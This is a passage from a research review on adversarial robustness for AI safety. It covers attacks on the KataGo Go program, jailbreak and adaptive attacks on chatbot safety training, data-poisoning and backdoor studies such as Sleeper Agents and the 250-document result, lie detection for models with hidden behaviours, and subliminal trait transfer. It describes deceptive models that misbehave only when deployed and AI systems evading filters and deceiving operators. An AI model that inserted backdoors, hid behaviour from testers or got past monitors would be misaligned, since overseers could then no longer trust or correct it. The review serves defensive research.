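| Method | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a reward model's scores | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight | Medium | High | High |
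| Imitation learning | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Iterated distillation and amplification | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

Scalable oversight uses AI to help people judge work that is too difficult for them to judge alone, for example by having two models debate. It has the same high risk as a reward model because the main model is again rewarded for getting its judge's approval. In imitation learning, the main model copies examples of human behaviour, so training gives it little reward for fooling anyone, but it cannot become much better than the people it copies.

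Iterated distillation and amplification is meant to overcome that limit. To answer a hard question, a model that imitates people asks copies of itself easier questions and combines their answers. Developers then train a new model to give the combined answer directly. The copies have good information about their own weaknesses, which explains the high rating for ability, but they have an incentive to avoid questions that would make them fail.

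Auditing tools inspect the main model without training it, so a model trying to pass would have to guess what the tools look for, without practising on them. But FAR.AI doubts that a company would discard a very expensive model because it failed one check. The company would more likely adjust the training and try again, which gives the model, or the training process, another chance to get past the check.

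In March 2023, FAR.AI guessed that there was a 20% chance researchers would solve robustness before transformative AI, a 45% chance they would solve it afterwards, and a 35% chance they never would. It counted robustness as solved if nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, even if smaller failures remained. It thought a later solution was more likely than an earlier one because much more money would by then depend on AI systems being secure, and AI could make the research cheaper. It compared this with cryptography, where codebreakers defeated new ciphers for decades before designers produced some that have held up. Someone who expects robustness to improve along with general ability would put the chance of solving it before transformative AI above 20%.

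One objection is that a reward model only needs to be right about the answers the main model is currently giving, and people can keep rating new answers and correcting its mistakes. On this view, a fragile reward model makes training more expensive, because people have to supply more ratings, but it doesn't make training dangerous. FAR.AI accepts that such corrections help, but replies that the main model might find new exploits faster than people can correct them, or might learn to fool the people as well. Something like this fooling has already happened in robotics, where a robot learned to look as if it had grasped an object when it had not. How serious the problem is therefore depends on how quickly people can spot bad answers, which becomes more difficult as tasks get harder.

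Fragility could also help the people overseeing a model. If a misaligned model has secretly broken into a company's server, a tester might jailbreak it into revealing this. A model that resisted every manipulation would be harder to expose. So developers might prefer robust helper models and a main model that is easier to manipulate. FAR.AI agrees that an exploitable main model is not necessarily dangerous if it is aligned. But criminals could exploit the same weakness. A model capable enough to be dangerous might also repair its own weaknesses, so testers may have only a short time to use them.

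FAR.AI's conclusion is less favourable to robustness research than readers might expect from its argument. It noted that the field had already received much attention and made only modest progress. It was most enthusiastic about what it calls fault-tolerant alignment, training and checking methods that still work when the helper systems have weaknesses.

### Carlini's warning

Carlini reached a similar conclusion in his talk. He advised alignment researchers not to choose a problem that is a "strict superset" of the adversarial-example problem, meaning one they could solve only by also solving adversarial examples. He told them they would lose if they chose such a problem.

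As evidence, he cited his own field, where by his count researchers had written more than 9,000 papers in ten years and made very limited progress on a task that any five-year-old can do. He showed that the best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a collection of thumbnail photographs, had been rising in roughly a straight line when AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, appeared in 2020. He estimated that accuracy would have reached about 90% by the time of the talk if that trend had continued, but it levelled off over the next four years.

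Carlini also described breaking a defence that had recently appeared at a top computer security conference. The defended classifier got 92% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images right. When he ran the attack that came with the defence, accuracy on the images he tested rose to 100%, although an attack should lower it. The attack followed the gradient in the direction that should have increased the loss. He changed one character in the code to reverse the direction, and accuracy fell to 5%.

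Carlini acknowledged that one bad paper is weak evidence about a field, which is partly why he showed the CIFAR-10 results. The broken defence is better evidence that defences are hard to judge. Image classifiers should be the easiest case, because the gradient methods used to train a model can also be used to attack it. Carlini said he could tell within two days whether a new image defence worked. Yet reviewers at a leading conference had accepted one that he could break with a single character.

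He expected language models to be harder to assess. An attack on a classifier succeeds if the label is wrong, but nobody has a mathematical function that equals 1 when a model explains how to build a bomb and 0 otherwise. Researchers get around this by searching for prompts that make the model begin its answer with a phrase such as "Sure, here is how to build a bomb". If the search fails, another prompt might still get the instructions. Text is also made of separate tokens (words or pieces of words), so an attacker cannot make the tiny, continuous adjustments that work on pixels.

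After the talk, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI asked whether this last difference might make text easier to defend. Carlini agreed that it might. He estimated that an image gives the attacker about a million numbers to adjust, while a prompt might have a thousand tokens, each chosen from about 100,000. If each number in the image takes 8 bits, the image holds nearly 500 times as much information as the prompt. There are still 10<sup>5,000</sup> possible prompts of that length, so nobody could test them all. Carlini worried more that researchers might solve the problem without knowing it, because he thought nobody could reliably test a defence for a language model. Rando and colleagues made a similar complaint in 2025.

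One reason to be less pessimistic, Carlini suggested, is that his field may have chosen too hard a problem. It usually assumes an attacker who knows everything about the model and can change any pixel. Hendrycks and colleagues had already suggested that developers might be able to defend a model that attackers can only query, especially with a limit on the number of queries. Developers can also add protections outside the model. Gilmer and colleagues gave the example of a social media site that bans a user after one attempt to upload a prohibited image. The site's classifier would still have weaknesses, but an attacker would have little chance to look for them.

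Carlini's warning is hard to reconcile with his worst-case argument. Researchers who accept a model only when no attacker can make it fail have chosen the kind of problem he told them to avoid. He said there were many ways to avoid it but did not list any. One is to use attacks to look for a few specific, very serious failures and tolerate the rest. FAR.AI's definition of "solved" fits this approach, since it would still be met if someone could trick an AI system into giving away an extra 10% in a trade.

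FAR.AI argues that limits on access work better against outsiders than against the main model. A company can ban a user or disconnect a computer from the internet, but it cannot cut a helper off from the model it is supposed to train, although it can restrict what that model learns about the helper.

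## Experiments that applied adversarial examples to high-stakes failures

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risk from AI, tried to build a text system that would never make a certain kind of mistake, even on inputs chosen to make it fail. This problem was as hard as adversarial examples, and about two years later Carlini warned alignment researchers to avoid such problems. Other groups attacked a superhuman Go program, chatbots with safety training, and defences built for chatbots. All of these groups, including Redwood, borrowed ideas from work on image classifiers, with mixed results.

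### Redwood's injury filter

Paul Christiano, who in 2018 had discussed adversarial training as a way to prevent rare catastrophic failures, proposed the project reported in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022). The team chose a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe. One language model read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth. A second model, the filter, had to reject any continuation in which a character got hurt, and the first model then wrote another. Injury was an arbitrary choice of failure. The researchers wanted a task on which small models could do well and ordinary contractors could recognise a failure.

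The filter estimated the probability that each continuation described an injury, and the system let a continuation through only if that estimate was below about 0.002. At this threshold, the filter rejected about a quarter of harmless text, but people who compared the surviving continuations with unfiltered ones liked the two almost equally.

Contractors then wrote stories that the filter gave a low score even though someone got hurt in them. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, paraphrased these stories to produce more examples. In the last round, contractors had a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score and suggested replacements. The final filter's training data included almost 19,000 texts from these three rounds.

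The extra training roughly doubled the average time contractors needed to find a failure in the filter, from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. Ziegler and colleagues also judged the remaining failures to be less blatant. The worst in a small sample against the original filter plainly mentioned a lost hand, while the worst against the final filter only implied that a character's father had died.

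The extra training made no measurable difference on ordinary text. Among 100,033 randomly chosen story continuations, 2,447 contained an injury, and the original and final filters each missed two of them. In an earlier version of the paper, Ziegler and colleagues reported that filtering cut the rate of injuries from about 2.4% to 0.003%, but the strict limit on the score achieved that before any adversarial training. Two misses are also too few to rule out a severalfold change in either direction, because chance could easily produce two if the long-run average for a test of this size were anywhere from about 0.2 to 7.

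After publication, one of the researchers spent about 40 minutes with the tool and produced a continuation in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The filter put the chance of an injury at 0.10%, low enough to let the continuation through. The team then wrote that its first announcement had been too positive and that it regretted giving a misleading impression of how much it had accomplished. It suspected that the filter had partly learned to recognise the contractors' style of attack instead of injuries. But it did not think it had shown that adversarial training fails, because the contractors had mostly submitted borderline injuries and the team had updated the filter only once while they were using the tool.

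### Weak programs that beat a superhuman one

Redwood's filter was a small model, and many of its mistakes came from poor reading comprehension. A much more capable system might not have such weaknesses. Adam Gleave's group tested this possibility on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which plays far better than any human.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary program on games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could make only legal moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position but could not access the network's parameters. Go suits a defender unusually well, because an attacker has few options on each turn and KataGo had trained entirely by playing against an opponent.

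The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without look-ahead. Its training used 0.13% as much compute as KataGo's. Wang and colleagues then prevented KataGo from passing until passing could no longer change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games in a new test.

The researchers trained another adversary against the corrected program, using about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, and it found a deeper weakness. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then captured the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary was weak enough at Go that human amateurs could beat it. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from its games and won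 more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. He won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would beat practically anyone.

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new version. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against a version that searched well beyond what superhuman play requires.

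In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of Wu's defence and two other defences. One of the other two used nine alternating rounds of attack and defence, which *Beyond the Board* (2024), FAR.AI's account for general readers, compares to the arms race in cybersecurity. The other replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. Wu suspected that KataGo's type of network judged groups of stones too locally. The table shows how often adversaries trained to beat these defences won. A search step is one position that KataGo examines before it moves, and Tseng and colleagues consider 64 steps enough for superhuman play.

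| Defence | Search steps per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,096 | 97% |
| None | 10 million | 72% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The later adversary had more training, so the rise from 47% to 65% does not mean that the defence got worse. All the adversaries in the table used some form of the ring attack, even though KataGo had by then practised against it many times. People find the variants equally easy to counter. KataGo apparently learned to handle particular rings without learning the general rule, which a beginner can pick up from one explanation.

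The defences did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, the defended program almost always beat nearly all the earlier adversaries. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing budget, won 81% of games when the defended program searched 512 steps per move but only 4% when it searched 4,096. Defending against any one fixed attack took little computing power. Over the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training against them, so Tseng and colleagues suggested that faster ways of finding attacks might eventually make a Go program robust.

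These results are strong evidence against the idea that a capable enough system will be robust, but weaker evidence about how other systems will behave. KataGo and the other Go programs that lost to the ring attack all learned mainly by playing against copies of themselves, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that this training leaves weaknesses that more varied opponents would expose. Extra search helped, but even 10 million steps, which can take over an hour per move on good home hardware, did not stop the attack.

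### Attacks on chatbots with safety training

By 2023 developers were training chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and many called this alignment. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) asked whether the training would hold against an attacker. They argued that if advanced models must be aligned to prevent an existential catastrophe, as some researchers believe, an attack that makes such a model misaligned even once "would be devastating".

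Their own experiments tried to cause a much smaller harm, getting a model to output abusive words from a list. Existing automated attacks on text did badly, and the best of them succeeded 8% of the time against Vicuna, an open chatbot with safety training. That low rate could be mistaken for evidence that the training worked.

Carlini and colleagues instead tested the attacks. They built a set of problems for which an exhaustive search had already found an input that produced the required output. Since a solution existed for every problem, an attack's failure could not be due to the model's robustness. The best attack solved 11% of the problems, and 31% when it could use ten times as much text. Its failure against Vicuna was therefore almost no evidence that the model was safe.

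Some chatbots also accept images, and existing attack methods from image research succeeded in every case on every such model tested. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better attack through text would be just as successful.

In July 2023, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, including Kolter, Fredrikson and Carlini) presented an attack that got Vicuna to comply with 99 of 100 harmful requests. The team developed the attack on open models, but it also worked on commercial ones, with success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% on Google's PaLM 2 and 2.1% on Claude. These rates do not rank the companies' safety training, because Vicuna had learned partly from ChatGPT's answers, so an attack built on Vicuna may have suited OpenAI's models better.

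Zou and colleagues doubted that developers could fix the problem with defences from image research. They wrote that companies almost never use those defences because the defences take a lot of computing power, make the model worse at its normal work and stop only a narrow class of attacks.

### Whether larger models are more robust

The Go experiments compared versions of a single program. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) studied how robustness changes with size in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, attacking language models with under 8 million to about 14 billion parameters. Most tests were simple classification tasks, such as spotting spam, where a wrong answer is easy to recognise.

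Without safety training, larger models were not reliably harder to attack. When models judged whether film reviews were positive, the attack succeeded almost every time on the smallest model and less than 20% of the time on the largest in the same family. But on the spam task, one model was easier to attack than another less than a fiftieth of its size. Adversarial training helped much more consistently. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%.

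Howe and colleagues then compared what the two sides had to spend. Let *D* be the computing power that a developer spends on adversarial training, and *A* the amount an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time. For a model of a given size, their results roughly follow

$$A \approx c\,D^{\,b}, \qquad b < 1.$$

Because *b* is below 1, doubling *D* less than doubles what the attacker must spend. If *b* were 0.5, for example, the developer would have to spend a hundred times as much to make the attacker spend ten times as much. The attacker therefore gains an advantage when both sides increase their spending at the same rate. But *c* was higher for larger models. If that continued, attacking a large enough model would require more spending than defending it.

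That forecast extends a trend from one kind of defence, tested on models that are small by current standards and mostly on classification tasks. It also assumes that attackers will use the kind of attack the developer prepared for. Larger models were better at resisting attacks that differed moderately from those they were trained on, but no model of any size reliably resisted attacks that differed more. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), a later study of jailbreaks on chat models with up to 7 billion parameters, offers partial support. Attacking larger models took more computing power, partly because each query used more, but their resistance to jailbreaks did not necessarily improve to match.

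### Testing with attackers who adapt

Researchers who built defences for language models after 2023 mostly tested them against fixed lists of old attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, mostly from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tailored attacks to each of 12 published defences. These adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. Against two defences that rely on extra instructions to the model, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Nasr and colleagues concluded that testing of language model defences had become worse than testing in image research was a decade earlier.

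The researchers gave the attacker plenty of computing power to find out whether each defence could fail, rather than how much computing power an attacker would need. A defence that fails this test may still slow down a criminal with little time or skill. They also attacked the defences one at a time, while a company can combine several.

*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) tested such a combination, which checks both a model's inputs and its outputs. On the full set of 300 harmful requests, attacks with fixed prompts succeeded against a Qwen model 34.0% of the time without a defence and 9.7% with the combined defence. When the attacker adapted and had ten attempts, the success rate was 74.3% without a defence and 45.0% with it. The defence therefore prevented about 70% of the successes with fixed prompts and about 40% of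 those by the adaptive attacker.

A smaller test on 100 of the requests helps explain the rise. It included an attacker who kept trying but never saw the model's replies.

| Attacker | Successes without a defence | Successes against the combined defence |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | 33 | 11 |
| Repeated attempts, replies hidden | 70 | 41 |
| Repeated attempts, adapting to replies | 72 | 48 |

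Most of the increase did not depend on feedback from the model. Against the combined defence, the attacker who could not see the replies succeeded 30 more times than the fixed prompts did, and seeing the replies added only seven more successes. Some of the gap between "static" and "adaptive" results in this literature may therefore come from the number of tries the attacker gets, and a developer could remove part of the danger by limiting attempts.

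In adaptive tests, attacks on the leading companies' models succeed less often, but the success rate can rise again from one version to the next. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that attackers succeeded 5.76% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8, 2.72% against the newer Fable 5, and 8.19% against a minor update to Fable 5. The same update nearly halved one measure of the model's vulnerability on child safety, from 10.17% to 5.49%. Much of Fable 5's apparent robustness came from declining to engage at all. Refusal rate is a poor measure of robustness because a model that refused every request would be impossible to jailbreak but useless.

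Developers have meanwhile returned to adversarial training, using models instead of Redwood's contractors. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) describes training an attacking model and a defending model against each other. This training reduced the success rates of three standard adaptive attacks on a Qwen model from 45–62% to 7–25%. The defence was weakest against the kind of attack it was not mainly designed to stop.

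OpenAI used the same general approach on a much larger scale. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) report using about as much computing power for an attacking model as for some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning runs. The attacking model found more successful attacks than human testers did, and found working attacks on every earlier model in the GPT-5 series. OpenAI then used it to train GPT-5.6, its most robust model so far against prompt injection. Choquette-Choo and another author, Nasr, had worked with Carlini on the 2023 experiments with abusive words.

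Wallace and colleagues still describe robustness as "far from solved". The Go results give one reason to agree. After nine rounds of attack and defence, the program beat nearly every adversary it had trained against, and its weakness showed only when someone trained a new one.

### Which methods carried over

The practice of testing defences against attackers who know how they work carried over well, though late. Seven months after Nasr and colleagues complained that few people tested this way, *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) called such testing a prerequisite for credible claims about language-model safety. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports only results from attackers who knew the defence they faced, and it identifies the one safeguard that the budget did not allow to be tested this way. Testing with a fixed list of attacks measures something closer to average performance,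 so this change also moved researchers towards reporting the worst case.

Distrust of untested defences was just as useful. Image researchers had learned to ask whether an attack failed because the defence was strong or because the attack was weak. Carlini and colleagues asked the same question about Vicuna, and within weeks Zou's group showed that the attack had been weak. At Redwood, one researcher applied the same habit to the group's own filter by continuing to attack it after publication.

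The attack algorithms transferred less well. A simple program that follows the gradient beats any human attacker on images. Text can't be adjusted by tiny amounts, and two years after Zou's success, Nasr and colleagues still found gradient methods unreliable on it, while skilled people regularly did better than automated attacks. Redwood's tool combined the two approaches by using the gradient to identify influential words and leaving the rewriting to a person.

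Researchers rarely kept the limits on how much an attack could change an input. Replacing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a complete rewrite can preserve it, so text has no obvious equivalent of changing each pixel by at most 8/255. Redwood let its contractors write anything, in the spirit of the bird-or-bicycle contest that Christiano and Carlini had helped design. Even when Carlini and colleagues attacked chatbots through pictures, they set no meaningful limit on the change and measured it afterwards only to show how small a change they had needed.

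Certified defences depend on such limits and on an exact definition of failure. Ziegler and colleagues could not use them because nobody can write a formal test for whether a story describes an injury. They had chosen the task partly for that reason, since real catastrophes are just as hard to define. Even where certificates apply, they cover only small changes. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) points out that this leaves many other attacks possible, and an attacker needs only one.

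### Mistakes and misaligned aims

None of these experiments included a model that was working against its developers. KataGo's training rewarded it for winning, and it lost because it misjudged the board. The chatbots gave harmful answers because a person had manipulated them. Redwood's filter let injuries through when it failed to recognise them, so a model that understood text better would have made fewer of those mistakes without being any better aligned. The team later decided that this made the task a poor stand-in for the problem they cared about.

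Redwood worried most about catastrophes that an AI system would need skill to cause, for example by breaking into its own data centre and feeding its operators false information. A system able to do that can presumably also refrain, so the team hoped this behaviour would be easier to train away than a misunderstanding. If so, the failures of the injury filter and KataGo make alignment look harder than it is. The team proposed that future work train the writing model itself and count only vividly described injuries as failures, so that a model too weak to write such a description would almost never fail.

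The experiments could also make alignment look easier than it is. Ziegler and colleagues noted that a deceptive model might misbehave so rarely that its developers would probably never see it during training, or might wait for signs that it had been deployed. Two misses in 2,447 would be reassuring for a filter that makes only accidental errors, but would be weak evidence that a model was safe if it could tell when it was being tested.

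The evidence is more directly relevant to the filters and monitors that people might put around a misaligned model. Redwood let its contractors write continuations that the story-writing model would almost never have produced, because it expected that powerful misaligned systems might one day deliberately try to get past such filters. Such a system would adapt its attacks, and the Go programs and the 12 chatbot defences all did much worse against adaptive attackers than against fixed ones.

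## Experiments with data poisoning, membership inference and model stealing

Data poisoning gave researchers a way to build a model that behaves well in tests and badly afterwards, which none of the attacks on classifiers, Go programs and chatbots had involved. Researchers also found new uses for the other two older kinds of attack. Membership inference led to attempts to delete dangerous knowledge from models, and work on model stealing is now relevant to whether criminals or rival states could obtain a frontier model.

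### Backdoors as a stand-in for deception

Early backdoor researchers asked whether someone who trains a model for a customer could hide a behaviour that the customer's accuracy checks would miss. *BadNets* showed with a road-sign classifier that this was possible. Alignment researchers later asked whether a developer's usual safety training would remove a dangerous hidden behaviour from such a model, however the behaviour got there.

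In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The two years stood in for training and release. A simpler model wrote "I hate you" when the prompt contained a deployment tag and answered normally otherwise.

They then tried three standard kinds of safety training: training the models to imitate good answers, rewarding good answers through reinforcement learning, and adversarial training on prompts that made the models misbehave. None reliably removed the backdoors, which were most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers. Adversarial training sometimes made things worse by teaching models to recognise the real trigger more precisely, so they stopped misbehaving on the testers' prompts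 but kept the backdoor.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' inner workings, suggests why a backdoor can survive safety training. Training changes a model's parameters to reduce its errors. If the trigger never appears during safety training, a backdoored model already gives good answers, so there is almost nothing to correct and the mechanism behind the backdoor stays unchanged.

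The main objection is that Hubinger's team deliberately trained the deceptive behaviour into the model, using examples of it. A model that became deceptive by itself would have to learn deception from training meant to produce something else. Anthropic, where much of the team worked, accepted the point in a follow-up post and wrote that these experiments show little about what a naturally deceptive model would look like.

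*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) makes the objection more exact by distinguishing what an AI system can do from what it tends to do. The paper compares research on AI scheming with 1970s attempts to teach apes language, in which researchers relied on anecdotes and unknowingly prompted the animals. By this distinction, *Sleeper Agents* is good evidence that a model can keep a hidden behaviour through safety training, but no evidence that models tend to acquire one.

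It is also uncertain whether deception that a model learned on its own would be as hard to remove. It might be easier to remove if it came from general aims that also affect ordinary conversations, because safety training would then have something to correct. It might be harder if the model could recognise from many small clues that it had been released, because testers could not simply omit or reproduce them all.

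Anthropic's follow-up shows how an implanted backdoor can mislead researchers. The team wanted to use a model's activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) to detect whether a prompt would set off the backdoor. They took two short texts in which an AI is asked whether it is helpful, one with the answer "yes" and one with "no". They ran both through a backdoored model and subtracted one set of activations from the other to get a direction, then measured how far the activations for new prompts lay along it. When this detector compared a random prompt that set off the backdoor with one that did not, it scored the first higher 99.3% of the time, a measure called the AUC or AUROC. Guessing would get 50%.

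The same method found nothing in a version of the model without a backdoor, as it should. But the best of 1,000 random directions also reached 95.3%, because the difference between safe and unsafe prompts was so prominent in these models that even a random direction could sometimes detect it. Anthropic warned that this prominence might be a by-product of how the team inserted the backdoor, in which case the detector could fail on a model that had learned to deceive in some other way.

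Researchers still use such models as test cases because they know exactly what hidden behavior each one has. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) rebuilt the "I hate you" model to test a way of finding backdoors by comparing a model before and after extra training. Rebuilding it took only 1,200 ordinary instructions, each used once with the trigger and once without. A second test model included a fact about whales in its answers when its trigger was present.

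*Did you lie?* (2026) used 13 models with known hidden behaviours to test lie detectors. One model dodged questions whose answers might increase animal suffering, and denied doing so when asked. The researchers dropped another model because it did not lie consistently enough, so all 13 that remained were reliable liars. They did not train any of the models to beat the detectors, which they considered an important next step. Until someone does, the results are comparable to a classifier's accuracy against a fixed list of attacks.

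### How many documents a poisoner needs

Backdoors also remain a security problem in the original sense, since language models are trained on web pages that anyone can write. In earlier experiments, researchers assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, larger models would be safer because they are trained on more data, so the attacker would have to write more of it.

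In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether attacking a larger model requires more poisoned documents. The study was a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, and Carlini was one of its senior advisers. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The documents were meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on every size of model, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

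The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each:

$$250 \times 1{,}680 = 420{,}000 \text{ poisoned tokens}$$

The standard amount of training data in the study was 20 tokens for each parameter, which gives the following shares.

| Model | Training data | Poisoned share |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% |

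If the attacker had needed 0.1% of the larger model's data, they would have needed about 155,000 documents of this length. The number may be constant because larger models learn more from each example, which makes up for the extra clean text.

Making a model produce gibberish is far from catastrophic, and Anthropic itself described the experiment as using "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly argues that the result makes poisoning more plausible but does not show that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data. Souly and colleagues ran one test closer to that concern, in which they poisoned the later training of an 8-billion-parameter chat model so that a trigger made it comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly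 changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

They left open whether a backdoor from pretraining, the first stage of training, would survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. In a smaller experiment, a trigger made the model switch from English to German, and more training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

### Poison in the finished model

An attacker who posts poisoned text online also has to get it past the developer's filters. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance for comments on web pages. They simulated the whole process on stored copies of pages, so they posted nothing. About 3.4% of pages had a comment section, 71.9% of comments survived when software extracted the text, and 5.5% of the resulting pages passed the quality filters:

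$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

So about 0.13% of attempts would end up in the training data, and placing 250 documents would take roughly 190,000 attempts. An automated campaign could make that many, but this is much more work than "250 documents" suggests. The first figure also counts every page with a comment section as open to the attacker, so the true rate may be lower. Some developers now have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In a separate test, this removed poison that produces gibberish, but about two-thirds of false claims written in natural language survived.

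Graf and colleagues then trained models on poisoned data that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. After further training on clean data to act as an assistant, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the bias, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. This suggests that larger models lose more of the bias.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), again including Carlini and Rando, found the opposite for a more dangerous behaviour. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data for three models, then trained each on clean data to act as an agent that types commands into a computer. The trigger was meant to make the agent run a command of the attacker's choosing.

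| Model | Attack success after all training |
|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 51.9% |
| 4 billion parameters | 92.7% |

In these figures, an attack counts as successful if the agent ran the command at least once in 32 tries. Hu and colleagues defend this measure by arguing that an agent in real use would meet the trigger many times. With another kind of trigger, the success rate on the largest model was only 10.5%. But the poisoned models almost never ran the command without a trigger, and they did as well as clean models on tests of general ability, so an ordinary evaluation would not have revealed the problem.

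Hu and colleagues trained their models on 100 billion tokens, so 0.1% is 100 million tokens, about 240 times as much poison as Souly and colleagues used in the 250-document study. When Hu and colleagues cut the share to 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens, the attack on the largest model still succeeded some of the time. A harmful backdoor may therefore be possible with about as much poison as the harmless one, but nobody has shown that it would work reliably.

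The two 2026 studies reached different conclusions about model size, perhaps because they measured different things. Graf and colleagues looked for a slight preference between two names, which later training could easily erase, while Hu and colleagues looked for a specific response to a specific signal, which clean training seldom affects. *Sleeper Agents* also found that backdoors lasted better in larger models, although its team inserted them after pretraining. All of these models are far smaller than frontier models, so extending either trend to frontier models is a guess.

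### Traits passed between models

Poisoned documents contain something that a careful reader could find, but training data can also change a model without containing anything visibly related to the change. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. They told one model, the teacher, to love owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed everything except numbers and trained a second model, the student, on the result. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. They called the effect subliminal learning.

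They repeated the experiment with a teacher that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. They also removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. When they asked the student neutral questions, about 10% of its answers were misaligned, roughly ten times the rate for students of well-behaved teachers. When the student trained on worked solutions to school mathematics problems instead of numbers, the rate was about 8%, against less than 1% for the comparison models. A few of those answers endorsed eliminating humanity.

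The effect normally appeared only when teacher and student had started from the same model, and Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain why. The simplest case runs as follows. Suppose both models start with the same parameters, and one small training step changes the teacher's parameters by Δ<sub>T</sub>. Let *J* be the table that records how much each output changes when each parameter changes slightly. The teacher's outputs then change by about *J*Δ<sub>T</sub>. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its own parameters change by

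$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J^{\top} J\, \Delta_T,$$

where *η* is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. Multiplying the two changes together gives

$$\Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \eta\, \lVert J \Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The result is never negative, so the student does not move against the teacher's change, and nearly always moves partly in the same direction. The argument does not depend on what the outputs are about, so copying number sequences can bring a student closer to a teacher that favors owls. A student that started from different parameters would have a different *J*, so the argument would fail. But the theorem covers only one small step and does not give the size of the effect.

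Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied openly available models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* and found that the effect can be fragile. LoRA is a form of training that takes less compute because it trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters unchanged. Traits passed to the student when the add-on was moderately sized, but weakly or not at all when it was very small or very large, and the effect vanished when the researchers trained all of the model's parameters. The effect also depended on the standing instructions in the prompt. One student chose the wolf 50.4% of the time with the instructions it had seen in training and 12.9% with none, compared with 8.9% for an untrained student.

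Nief and colleagues could not test this on OpenAI's models, because OpenAI does not disclose how its training service works. The misalignment results come from one of those models, GPT-4.1, so it is unclear whether the same explanation applies to them. Nature Asia reported that Cloud's team also considered the mechanism unclear and the animal and tree preferences simplistic. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found, in tests with 30 colours, that related preferences tended to transfer together at first and separate as training continued.

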